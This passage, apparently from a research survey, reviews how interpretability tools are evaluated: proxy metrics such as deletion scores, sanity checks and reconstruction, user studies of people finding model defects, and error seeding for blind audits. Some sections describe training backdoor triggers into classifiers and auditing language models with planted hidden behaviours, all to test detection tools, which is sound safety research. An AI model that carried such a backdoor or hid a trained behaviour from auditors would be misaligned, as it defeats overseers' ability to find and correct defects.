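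Deletion and insertion scores both depend partly on how the researcher removes or restores pixels. If a restored region is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon, which is one reason Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image instead of a blank one. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022), deletion gives higher scores to maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that are more spread out.

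A more serious problem is that almost any damage to an input can disrupt a model's output. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed 20% of the words from a piece of code that a model had classed as vulnerable to attack. Removing the words that either of two attribution methods rated most important lowered the model's score by about 72%. Removing words at random lowered it by 88%, so the test would rate the random choice as the best explanation.

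Even without these flaws, a deletion score would measure usefulness only if a person who sees the important region can tell what information the model uses from it. This is the same assumption as perfect bug understanding, applied to a patch of an image instead of a line of code.

### Scrambling the model

A heat map can look convincing and have nothing to do with the model. An edge detector, for example, traces the outlines in any photograph, and the result resembles an explanation of why a classifier recognised the object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a check for this. The researcher computes a map, replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, computes the map again and measures how similar the two are. One version randomizes the layers cumulatively, starting with those nearest the output, and another randomizes a single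 layer at a time. The usual measures of similarity include the rank correlation between the pixels' importance values:

similarity = rank correlation(map from trained weights, map from random weights)

A method passes if the similarity is low. For the simple model *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, an explanation based on gradients is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it changes when the weights do. A companion test compares the maps of a normally trained model with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found independent of both the weights and the training data.

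Guided backpropagation may have failed the check because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for a trained model and looked different for a random one. Researchers still use the check, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduced an image classifier and its maps.

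The check relies only on the assumption that nobody can debug a model with a picture that would look the same for any other model, which is hard to dispute. But passing is weak evidence that a tool is useful. Plain gradient maps also passed in the 2021 study, yet another team dropped them after a pilot with users because the maps were too noisy to read.

### Overlap with a known region

Other metrics compare the map with a box that a person has drawn around the object in the picture. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box:

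pointing accuracy = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

Intersection over union, or IoU, takes the whole highlighted region into account:

IoU = area in both the region and the box ÷ area in either

A stricter variant, weakly supervised localization, draws a box around the highlighted region and counts the map as correct if that box and the object's annotated box have an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5.

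All three assume that the user needs to see the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a map that correctly shows the road would lose marks. This problem is more serious when the goal is to find defects. If the classifier from the earlier example labels a cow on a beach "camel" because of the sand, a map that wrongly highlights the cow scores higher than one that correctly highlights the sand.

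A researcher can avoid this by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. He and colleagues train a backdoor into a model, so that a small pattern called a trigger makes it output a label of their choice. They save the model at intervals during this training and calculate at each point

trigger coverage = trigger features marked important ÷ all trigger features

Coverage should rise as the backdoor gets stronger, so a method's score is the correlation between its coverage and the probability of the chosen label. In the paper's example, saliency maps scored 0.979, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs, scored 0.607. In this test, the region counted as correct is one the model uses, but a person who didn't know about the trigger would still have to realise that a highlighted patch in the corner caused the wrong label.

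### Reconstruction, and a perfect score that teaches nothing

For tools that describe activations, a common score is how well a second network can rebuild the activation from the tool's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it for their natural-language autoencoders as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the mean of all activations. An FVE of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0.

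A tool can get a perfect score and be useless to a reader. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier has a layer with only two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, and that four kinds of picture are equally common. Two tools put the activations into words:

| Picture | Activation (animal, background) | Text from tool A | Text from tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1) | "lamp" | "grassy background" |
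| Cow on sand | (1, −1) | "seven" | "sandy background" |
| Camel on grass | (−1, 1) | "river" | "grassy background" |
| Camel on sand | (−1, −1) | "blue" | "sandy background" |

The mean activation is (0, 0), and the average squared distance from it is 2. Tool A's reconstructor has learned the code, so it turns "seven" back into (1, −1) without error and the FVE is 1. Tool B's reconstructor can recover the background but not the animal, so its best guess for the animal is 0. Its average squared error is 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. Although Tool B scores half as much as Tool A, it is more useful to a developer who wants to know why the cow on the beach came out as "camel", because it gives a clue where Tool A gives only "seven".

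Before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began training on ordinary summaries first, the text in some of their early runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The FVE depends on what a network can recover from the text, and a person may recover much less.

They tested the finished tool for hidden codes by paraphrasing its texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. As the FVE rose during training, the texts also scored better on five tests of whether they revealed known facts about the input, though some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on one test for Claude Opus 4.6). Over the same period the writing got worse, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same. The FVE was also a poor guide to which tool was better. The version for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than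 those for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests, although differences between the models make that comparison hard to interpret.

### Language models as scorers

A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, far too many for people to describe by hand. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, explain how researchers automate the work. One language model, the explainer, describes each feature from texts that activate it. Another model, the scorer, receives the description and tests whether it distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. In a simple version,

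description score = texts sorted correctly ÷ texts sorted

A feature that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" responds to spelling mistakes. If the explainer describes a shared topic instead, the scorer will sort new texts badly and the description will get a low score.

Language models both write and score the descriptions of features, with no correct description to compare against, so an error they share can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues add that different scoring methods can rate the same description differently, and that a low score may reflect a flaw in either the description or the feature. A high score can also mislead. For example, two features may split the vocabulary of mathematics arbitrarily between them. Each looks sound when scored alone, but a user who finds one inactive might wrongly conclude that the model is not processing mathematics. Kim and colleagues' system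 compares several explainers and scorers, treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability, and directs human experts to the features most worth checking.

Description scores are based on the assumptions that a person will understand the description as the scoring model does and that the user needs to know when a feature is active. However, the feature's effect on the output may matter more, as with the neuron that adds the name "John".

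The proxy closest to an actual search for defects uses a model whose defect the researchers already know. Sheshadri and colleagues used two such scores while developing the tools for AuditBench. For one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of a tool's outputs in a single prompt and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess is enough. For the other, the researchers tell Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the behaviour is, and it judges whether each output is strong evidence:

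strong-evidence score = models for which at least 10% of outputs are strong evidence ÷ all models tested

The judge's instructions account for the user by requiring it to reject outputs that are too generic and signals too subtle for an auditor skimming many outputs to notice. But the judge, unlike the auditor, knows the answer, so the score reflects usefulness to an auditor only if someone who doesn't know the behaviour could pick out the one useful output in ten and see what it points to. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than coming up with the right hypothesis.

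### Do the scores predict what people achieve?

By 2021 researchers had begun to check the metrics for heat maps against people's performance. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 lay participants. They looked at photographs with a classifier's label and confidence score and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heat map. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection covering 1,000 categories, and from a set covering 120 dog breeds.

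The researchers then correlated the accuracy of these decisions with the three overlap scores. For Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, the correlations on ImageNet were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localization. The correlations for Grad-CAM on the dogs, and for a second method on both collections, were between −0.12 and 0.07. The largest of these correlations, 0.22, accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

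These figures compare images, so they show that maps with better overlap scores were hardly more helpful, but not whether the metric would pick the better of two tools. The calculation also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, where participants just had to agree with it, so it didn't measure how well the maps expose mistakes.

The study also gave one group maps from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object and does not use the classifier. Randomizing the classifier's weights would not change these maps, so they would fail the scrambling check, whereas Grad-CAM passes it. Yet on ImageNet, participants were right 72.1% of the time with the unrelated maps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no map. The check correctly identifies which map depends on the model, but on this task that dependence made no measurable difference to participants'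 accuracy.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared whole tools. They recruited 1,150 people online for a forward-simulation task. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, and in most groups with heat maps too, then predicted its answers on seven new images without any maps. After *K* training images, a tool's usefulness was

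Utility-*K* = accuracy of people trained with the maps ÷ accuracy of people trained without them

A single score combines the rounds, and a score of 1 means no benefit. The first classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, the second separated two families of leaves, and the third often confused two species of fox.

| Heat-map method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
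| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

When Colin and colleagues plotted these figures against deletion scores, they found a weak and possibly negative relation. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. The comparison covers six methods and three tasks, and no method helped with one of the tasks. These results are enough to doubt that the tool with the best deletion score is the most useful, but not enough to conclude that it is the least useful. The ranking also changed with the task. Saliency was among the least useful methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves, so a proxy validated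 on one task may fail on another.

Colin and colleagues' explanation for the fox result bears on the assumption behind the deletion test. A heat map can show which region of an image a classifier uses, but not what it uses within that region, as with the sand under the cow. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar. The similarity was high in all the fox maps.

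Predicting a classifier's answers is a simplified task, and success at it may not carry over to real decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one experiment, participants predicted whether the AI would judge a meal to be above a certain fat content. In another, participants made that judgement themselves with the AI's advice. The AI's explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

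People predicting the AI's answers preferred and trusted the similar meals more, while people making the decision preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more. But the decision-makers caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. So people's preferences were not a safe guide in either the simplified task or the real one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study explanations they might otherwise skim.

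AuditBench is a newer test of whether interpretability tools for language models that score well are also useful, with an automated auditor in place of a person. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools with high judge-based scores did not always help the auditor.

### The case for proxies

Petsiuk and colleagues saw leaving people out of the test as a strength. People tend to approve of an explanation that matches their own reasoning, but a model may reach its output in a different way. A test that compares maps only with the model's behaviour avoids this bias.

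Proxies also make it practical to try many versions of a tool. To choose settings for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues tried nine steering strengths, eleven filter thresholds for the sparse autoencoder and fifteen for the logit lens, each on 12 models. A user study for every setting would have been impractical, and participants could not have searched again for a hidden behaviour they had already learned. The difference in cost between proxies and user studies is smaller for simple tasks. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one heat-map method on one task at about $50, less than a tenth of what Böhme and colleagues paid each professional in their debugging study.

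Proxies are probably most useful for ruling tools out. A saliency map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized cannot help anyone find a fault in those weights, however persuasive it looks, and a researcher can check for this in an afternoon without recruiting participants. The history of guided backpropagation is a reason to repeat the check on more than one kind of image before discarding a tool.

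A better proxy may also pick out good tools. He and colleagues report that explanation methods chosen by their trend-based tests, including the one with the backdoor trigger, did better at detecting misleading patterns models had learned. Those tests measure whether a method follows a change researchers made to the model or the input, so they are closer to the task of finding a defect than a test that deletes pixels from a photograph.

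## Studies of people using explanations to find model defects

Nguyen and colleagues asked people to check a classifier's individual answers, and Colin and colleagues asked them to predict those answers. A tester examining a model before its release has a broader task, deciding whether the model as a whole is fit to use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave 54 people this task in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using image classifiers with defects the researchers had created.

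### Five versions of a dog classifier

The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. On each screen they saw photographs of dogs from four breeds, the model's label for each photograph, and heat maps. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason, either by picking one of four prepared answers or in their own words.

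The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained to distinguish ten dog breeds. Participants judged a normal version, a version trained on random labels, and a version whose last layer the researchers had filled with random weights. They also saw the normal version applied to breeds missing from its training data. The remaining version had learned to rely on backgrounds, because its training photographs showed every dog of a breed in front of the same scene. Chihuahuas, for example, always had a blue sky behind them, and pugs always had a highway.

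The heat maps came from three methods. Besides the plain gradient, there was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, and integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients while the picture changes step by step from black to the real photograph. The paper gives these median ratings for three of the versions:

| Version of the classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
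|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Participants rejected the version with random labels, the one with a random last layer, and the one applied to unfamiliar breeds, mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. They rarely cited the heat maps as a reason.

The labels did not, however, reveal the defect in the version that relied on backgrounds. Its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs, so it could give the right label for the wrong reason, and people could find hints of the problem only in the heat maps. With each of the three methods, a majority said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some would still have recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that even if a method can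 reveal this kind of defect, people using it might not make reliable decisions.

The maps were probably not to blame. In a separate test without participants, the researchers trained a network on birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. With no animal in the picture, it could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time. They compared the maps from 15 methods with a reference based on the map of the empty background. Similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. A stricter reference, which weighted the whole background equally and the animal at zero, gave lower scores, from 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.1 for the other two.

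Participants may also have had good reasons to hesitate. They saw fixed images in an online survey, so they could not settle the question by testing the model on a Chihuahua in the snow. A model with correct labels and odd heat maps might also be good enough for a customer whose photographs all look like the test photographs. Still, the median was 2 with the gradient and SmoothGrad maps, against 4 for the normal version, so those maps did discourage most participants.

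Integrated gradients did not have this effect. With these maps, the average rating was 3.05 for the model that relied on backgrounds and 2.81 for the normal one, so people were, if anything, slightly more willing to sell the defective model. The study had no group that saw only the labels, so it cannot show how much any of the maps helped. Nearly everyone can tell a pug from a beagle, but Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the labels in a field they know nothing about.

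### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a defect

A tester who has heard that backgrounds are a problem will read an odd heat map differently from one who has not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated this difference in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious signal is something in the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In their example, an engineer has to check a model for detecting knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

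The researchers trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each case they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blur over the background. The hand model, for example, estimated bone age, and the tag appeared on the images of children before puberty. To check that a model had learned the signal, they took images that had no signal and that the model had placed in some other class, added the signal, and calculated

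spurious score = images that switch to the marked class ÷ images tested

A model counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

With both kinds of model available, they could ask what a heat map would reveal to a tester who knows about the tag and to one who does not. They measured the visual similarity of pairs of maps. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

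| Question | Maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map show a known tag? | Defective model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Do maps of untagged images look normal? | Defective and normal models' maps of the same untagged image | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Does the map show the tag when the model ignores it? | Normal model's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |

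The high scores are useful only when the tester already knows about the tag. That tester can select tagged X-rays and see that the map highlights the tag. However, the map also highlights the tag to some extent for a model that ignores it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model depends on it. When the signal was a blurred background, even the score for a known signal fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so a tester who suspected the blur could not have confirmed it from the map.

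Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal. Their similarity scores support this clearly for guided backpropagation but less so for the other three methods, whose scores of 0.35 to 0.39 indicate weak similarity and imply that the defective model's maps did look different. That difference would be little help in practice, because the engineer has no defect-free version of the model to compare it with.

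The study also covered two kinds of explanation that do not use heat maps, and both depend on the tester's choices. TCAV tests for concepts that the user defines by example. To test for the tag, the user collects images with tags, and TCAV measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to what those images share. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only for medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the defective and normal models. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the model's output for a test image. It exposes the tag if the tester happens to choose a tagged test image and notices that the top-ranked images also have tags.

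A tool that proposes its own concepts would avoid part of this problem. The researchers tried the first step of one such tool, cutting images into segments to use as candidate concepts. The segmentation picked out the tag in only 25% of the tested images and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

#### The blinded study

To find out what people could do with these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Some participants saw no explanation at all, which provided the comparison that the 2020 study had lacked. The ratings again ran from 1 to 5, and these were the medians:

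| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the defective model. Without a warning, people rated it 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. The explanations therefore had some effect even on people who did not know what to look for. This effect seems to reflect general unease more than detection, because 3 is the middle of the scale and the training-point ranking lowered the rating of the normal model by just as much. The warning didn't help people with heat maps, even though the tag was visible to them.

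#### Why the difference matters for an audit

Published demonstrations of explanation methods often look more convincing than the user studies. In one well-known demonstration, a heat map showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues argue that such successes mostly involve signals that somebody already knew about or suspected.

An auditor who already suspects the hospital tag can skip the heat map and use a simpler test, pasting the tag onto clean X-rays to see whether the model's answers change. The researchers calculated the spurious score this way, using only the model's inputs and outputs. The same test works on a planted trojan if the auditor knows the trigger. Explanations therefore work best when the auditor already suspects a specific signal, which is also when they are least needed. They have a clearer advantage when the suspected signal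 is hard to add to an input or remove.

Discovering unknown defects is the harder part of an audit and usually the reason for having one, since developers who knew what was wrong could test for it themselves. A tool that can only confirm suspicions could still help with this if the auditor had a long list of good guesses and enough time to try them all, but its value would then depend heavily on where the guesses came from.

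### Data scientists and tools they trust

The quality testers in these studies had no previous experience with the models they judged, and many had little training. Professionals who build models might do better. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about the problems they meet at work. They then built those problems into a dataset and watched 11 data scientists explore it with an interpretability tool. They surveyed another 197 to follow up the main findings.

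The dataset came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a generalized additive model, whose prediction is a sum of curves, one for each input, that the user can look at individually. The other five used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. All eleven had a tutorial and answered questions that pointed towards the planted problems.

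To imitate badly handled missing data, for instance, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age. This produced a spike in the predictions at 38. They asked all 11 participants about the relationship between age and income, and 4 identified the problem. Three noticed that education appeared twice in different forms, and three noticed that the categories for working hours were arbitrary. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same thing. In total, they found these four problems 11 times out of a possible 44. Ten of the 11 saw that a model from 1994 might not suit current data, but they could have worked that out from the date.

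Kaur and colleagues found that few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed, even though the tutorial had explained them. Some trusted the output because a chart existed or because the tool was publicly available. Participants also leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it. This happened even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, though less often among more experienced participants.

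Everyone in the observed group used an interpretability tool, so the study cannot show that the tools made people worse at finding problems. Data scientists with a plain spreadsheet might have missed the duplicate job titles too. Participants did better with one of the two tools, so the over-trust may depend partly on the design of the charts.

#### When people can see the whole model

People who misread SHAP charts might do better with a model simple enough to need no explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) tested this idea in randomized experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw house price predictions from models that behaved identically but differed in whether their workings were visible and whether they used few or many inputs.

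People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when that was to their advantage. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary of one of the findings, too much transparency can lead people to follow a model when it makes a mistake, because the extra information overwhelms them.

This is a demanding test of the idea that faithful explanations are useful. The participants saw the model itself, so the display was necessarily faithful, and they understood the model well enough to reproduce its calculations. Their decisions still did not improve. This supports the warning by Buçinca and colleagues that results on a prediction task may not carry over to real decisions.

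### Guessing where a model fails

In most of these experiments, participants judged the model or a prediction. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, instead asked people to describe where a model fails, then checked whether they were right. They used slice discovery algorithms, which search a labelled set of images for groups, or slices, that have something in common and on which the model makes many errors. A user who notices snow in most of a slice's images, for example, might conclude that the model misses stop signs in snow.

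The model detected everyday objects in photographs. Fifteen participants looked at slices, each shown as 20 images, and described in writing the weakness that each one suggested. The 40 slices came from two leading algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, and the researchers also showed random selections of the model's errors for comparison. The participants produced 180 hypotheses, an average of 12 each.

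To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched a large collection for up to 40 new photographs that fitted the description and ran the model on them. They then calculated

performance gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that fit the description

and counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the claim about snow is correct only if the model's accuracy on stop signs in snow is more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on stop signs in general.

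Participants were more likely to form a correct hypothesis from the algorithms' slices than from random errors. This comparison is realistic because a person without the tool would probably look through the model's mistakes. The errors were also the model's own rather than planted. However, the sample was small, and the algorithms did not always help.

Earlier evaluations had treated a slice as good if most of its images fitted one description. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between the number of images that fitted a participant's description and whether the description was correct. A description can fit most of a slice and still be wrong, because the algorithms choose a slice for its high error rate and can leave out many similar images that the model got right. For example, suppose a slice shows 20 stop signs that the model missed, 18 of them in snow. If 90% of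 all the stop signs in the collection are in snow, the model may be no worse in snow than anywhere else.

People shown the same slice also often described different weaknesses. One person may attribute the model's errors to snow and another to dim light, and nobody can tell from the pictures alone who is right. A company that acted on the wrong description would waste money collecting photographs that don't help.

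### Trials of tools for language models

These studies all tested older and simpler models, such as ResNet-50, small decision-tree ensembles and linear formulas for house prices. Their results are weak evidence about how well sparse autoencoders or activation oracles work on a current language model, but better evidence about people, whose habits of reading charts have probably changed less than the models have. Controlled studies of people finding defects in language models remain scarce, and two recent papers are examples of what researchers have done instead.

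In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized comparison. PatchLens is a browser tool for people without a background in AI. It displays the logit lens as a grid of words and lets the user drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. This copies the underlying activation across and shows whether the output changes. For example, if a user moves the correct cell from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model completes the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

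The researchers assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that illustrates the parts of a small language model. Everyone then took a 13-question test on how language models produce text. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The result is inconclusive, although it rules out any sizeable advantage for PatchLens on this test. PatchLens users reported less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8.

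The trial measured what people learned about language models in general. Participants did not have to find defects in a model, and both groups had a tool, so the trial does not estimate how much having a tool helps people in an audit.

Kim and colleagues used DECODE, their system for checking the automatic descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, to study a task closer to auditing. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy", but they were looking for faults in the features and their descriptions, not in the language model's behaviour. The researchers say they chose case studies over a controlled study because the field is young and the task "requires substantial domain knowledge".

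That reason applies to most of the newer tools. A controlled study needs enough people in each group to separate the tool's effect from differences in skill, and few people have worked with sparse autoencoders. Money was probably the smaller obstacle. The experts each received $210 for a three-hour session, less than half of what Böhme and colleagues paid each professional developer. Researchers can recruit novices in large numbers, as Lincroft and colleagues did, but novices can't do the experts' task without long training.

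The case studies are also limited by their small sample. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' final labels with a reference set, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. The experts scored 0.37, 0.40 and 0.41, while a fixed set of numerical thresholds with no human involved scored 0.36. A program assigned most of each expert's labels by extending the expert's judgements to the remaining features. The labels the experts assigned by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and pooling all three sessions raised the overall score to 0.62. Human judgement evidently helped, but one of the paper's authors had settled the reference labels with the help of a language model, so the scores partly reflect agreement with that author.

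These results don't show what DECODE itself contributed, because no expert did the task without it. One expert who had previously checked features in spreadsheets said a tool like DECODE would have been much more convenient. The obvious control would have been a group of experts doing the task with spreadsheets.

### Comparison with developers

The developers in the fault-localization studies and the people in these experiments had some of the same difficulties, including with the order in which they looked at things. Parnin and Orso's participants jumped around the ranked list, often looking for a statement that would confirm an idea they already had. In the DECODE sessions, one expert read the automatic descriptions before the texts that activated the feature. For a feature described as "missing", the expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and marked the description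 as faulty. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The expert made reversals of this kind on three features. The other two experts always read the texts first and made none. With three people this is only an observation, but it agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that people who merely glanced at the source code at first tended to debug inefficiently.

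The order of inspection matters in another way for models, because a heat map covers only one image, while a ranked list covers the whole program. The tester has to choose which images to examine and may never open the one that shows the hospital tag.

People also need context to interpret what they see. A suspicious line meant little to developers who did not know what values the program had computed, and Enlighten did well by showing those values. An explanation of a single model answer has the same weakness. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) illustrates this with a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 for its contribution to a positive verdict. A user might conclude that more strongly positive words, such as "flawless", contribute at least as much. Across the test data, this rule held for 3.1% of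 such words. To be right 90% of the time, the rule would have to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, which would make it almost uninformative. The explanation may have been accurate for that one review, but it did not support a general claim about the model.

A third similarity is that confidence is a poor guide to success. The professionals in the study by Böhme and colleagues often submitted incorrect patches. A description that fitted nearly all the images in a slice was no more likely to be correct, and some data scientists were ready to deploy models based on explanations that made no sense. PatchLens users rated their own understanding at 3.45 out of 5 and Transformer Explainer users at 3.30, although the PatchLens group answered fewer questions correctly. Within each group, however, people who rated themselves higher tended to know more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52. Self-ratings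 may therefore help identify the better-informed users of one tool but mislead anyone choosing between tools.

The comparison is limited because a developer with a failing test knows that the program is wrong and only has to find out why, whereas the testers of the dog classifier saw correct labels and had to decide whether there was a fault at all. False alarms are a serious problem in that situation, since a tool that flags every model is no use to someone who must approve some of them. They were hardly a concern in fault-localization studies, because every program in those studies contained a bug.

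The studies also measured different outcomes. Xia and colleagues counted repaired bugs, while Adebayo and colleagues recorded how willing people were to recommend a model. A willingness rating of 3 could mean that a participant missed the defect, or noticed it and thought it tolerable. Of the studies that used models, the one by Johnson and colleagues comes closest to a developer study because it checked each answer against new data, but nobody tried to repair the model after diagnosing the defect.

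Finally, developers could rerun the program, and nearly all of those in the study by Xia and colleagues did so to check their guesses. People who judge a heat map in a survey can't test anything. When a tool does allow experiments, at least some people run them. In the PatchLens trial, 21 of the 32 participants wrote prompts from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer, although both tools accepted any text.

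## How a defect is planted and an audit is run blind

A tester who has found 25 errors in a program usually can't tell what share of its errors that is. To estimate the share, a colleague can add some errors on purpose and see how many the tester catches. Researchers now do something similar with neural networks by training a known defect into a model, then asking people or programs to find it.

### Seeding errors in software

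*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and traces the method to wildlife counts. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has tags. In a program, the added errors play the part of the tagged fish. Suppose someone seeds *t* errors, and a tester who doesn't know which they are finds *s* errors in total, of which *c* are seeded. Then

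estimated real errors = (*s* × *t* ÷ *c*) − *t*

This is the same as dividing the number of real errors found by the share of seeded errors found. In the report's example, a program has 80 real errors and someone adds 20. The tester finds 25 errors, of which 6 are seeded and 19 are real. Since 6 is 30% of the seeded errors, the estimate is 19 ÷ 0.3, or about 63. If 5 of the 25 had been seeded, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and with 4 it would have been 105.

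Estimates from such small counts are rough. In another example, where 25 errors are marked, 25 are found, and 4 are in both groups, the estimated total is 156, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 88 to 328. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, later showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method.

The formula also assumes that the tester is equally likely to find any error, seeded or real. According to the 1977 report, this is doubtful because some errors seem easy for anyone to find and others consistently hard. Suppose the tester finds 10 of the 20 seeded errors but only 8 of the 80 real ones, which are subtler. The formula then gives an estimate of 8 ÷ 0.5, or 16, real errors. The tester would believe that 8 real errors remained, when there were actually 72.

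The report considers sorting errors by difficulty and estimating each group separately. In its example, 200 of a program's 2,000 errors are hard and the tester finds none of them, so the method gives no estimate for that group.

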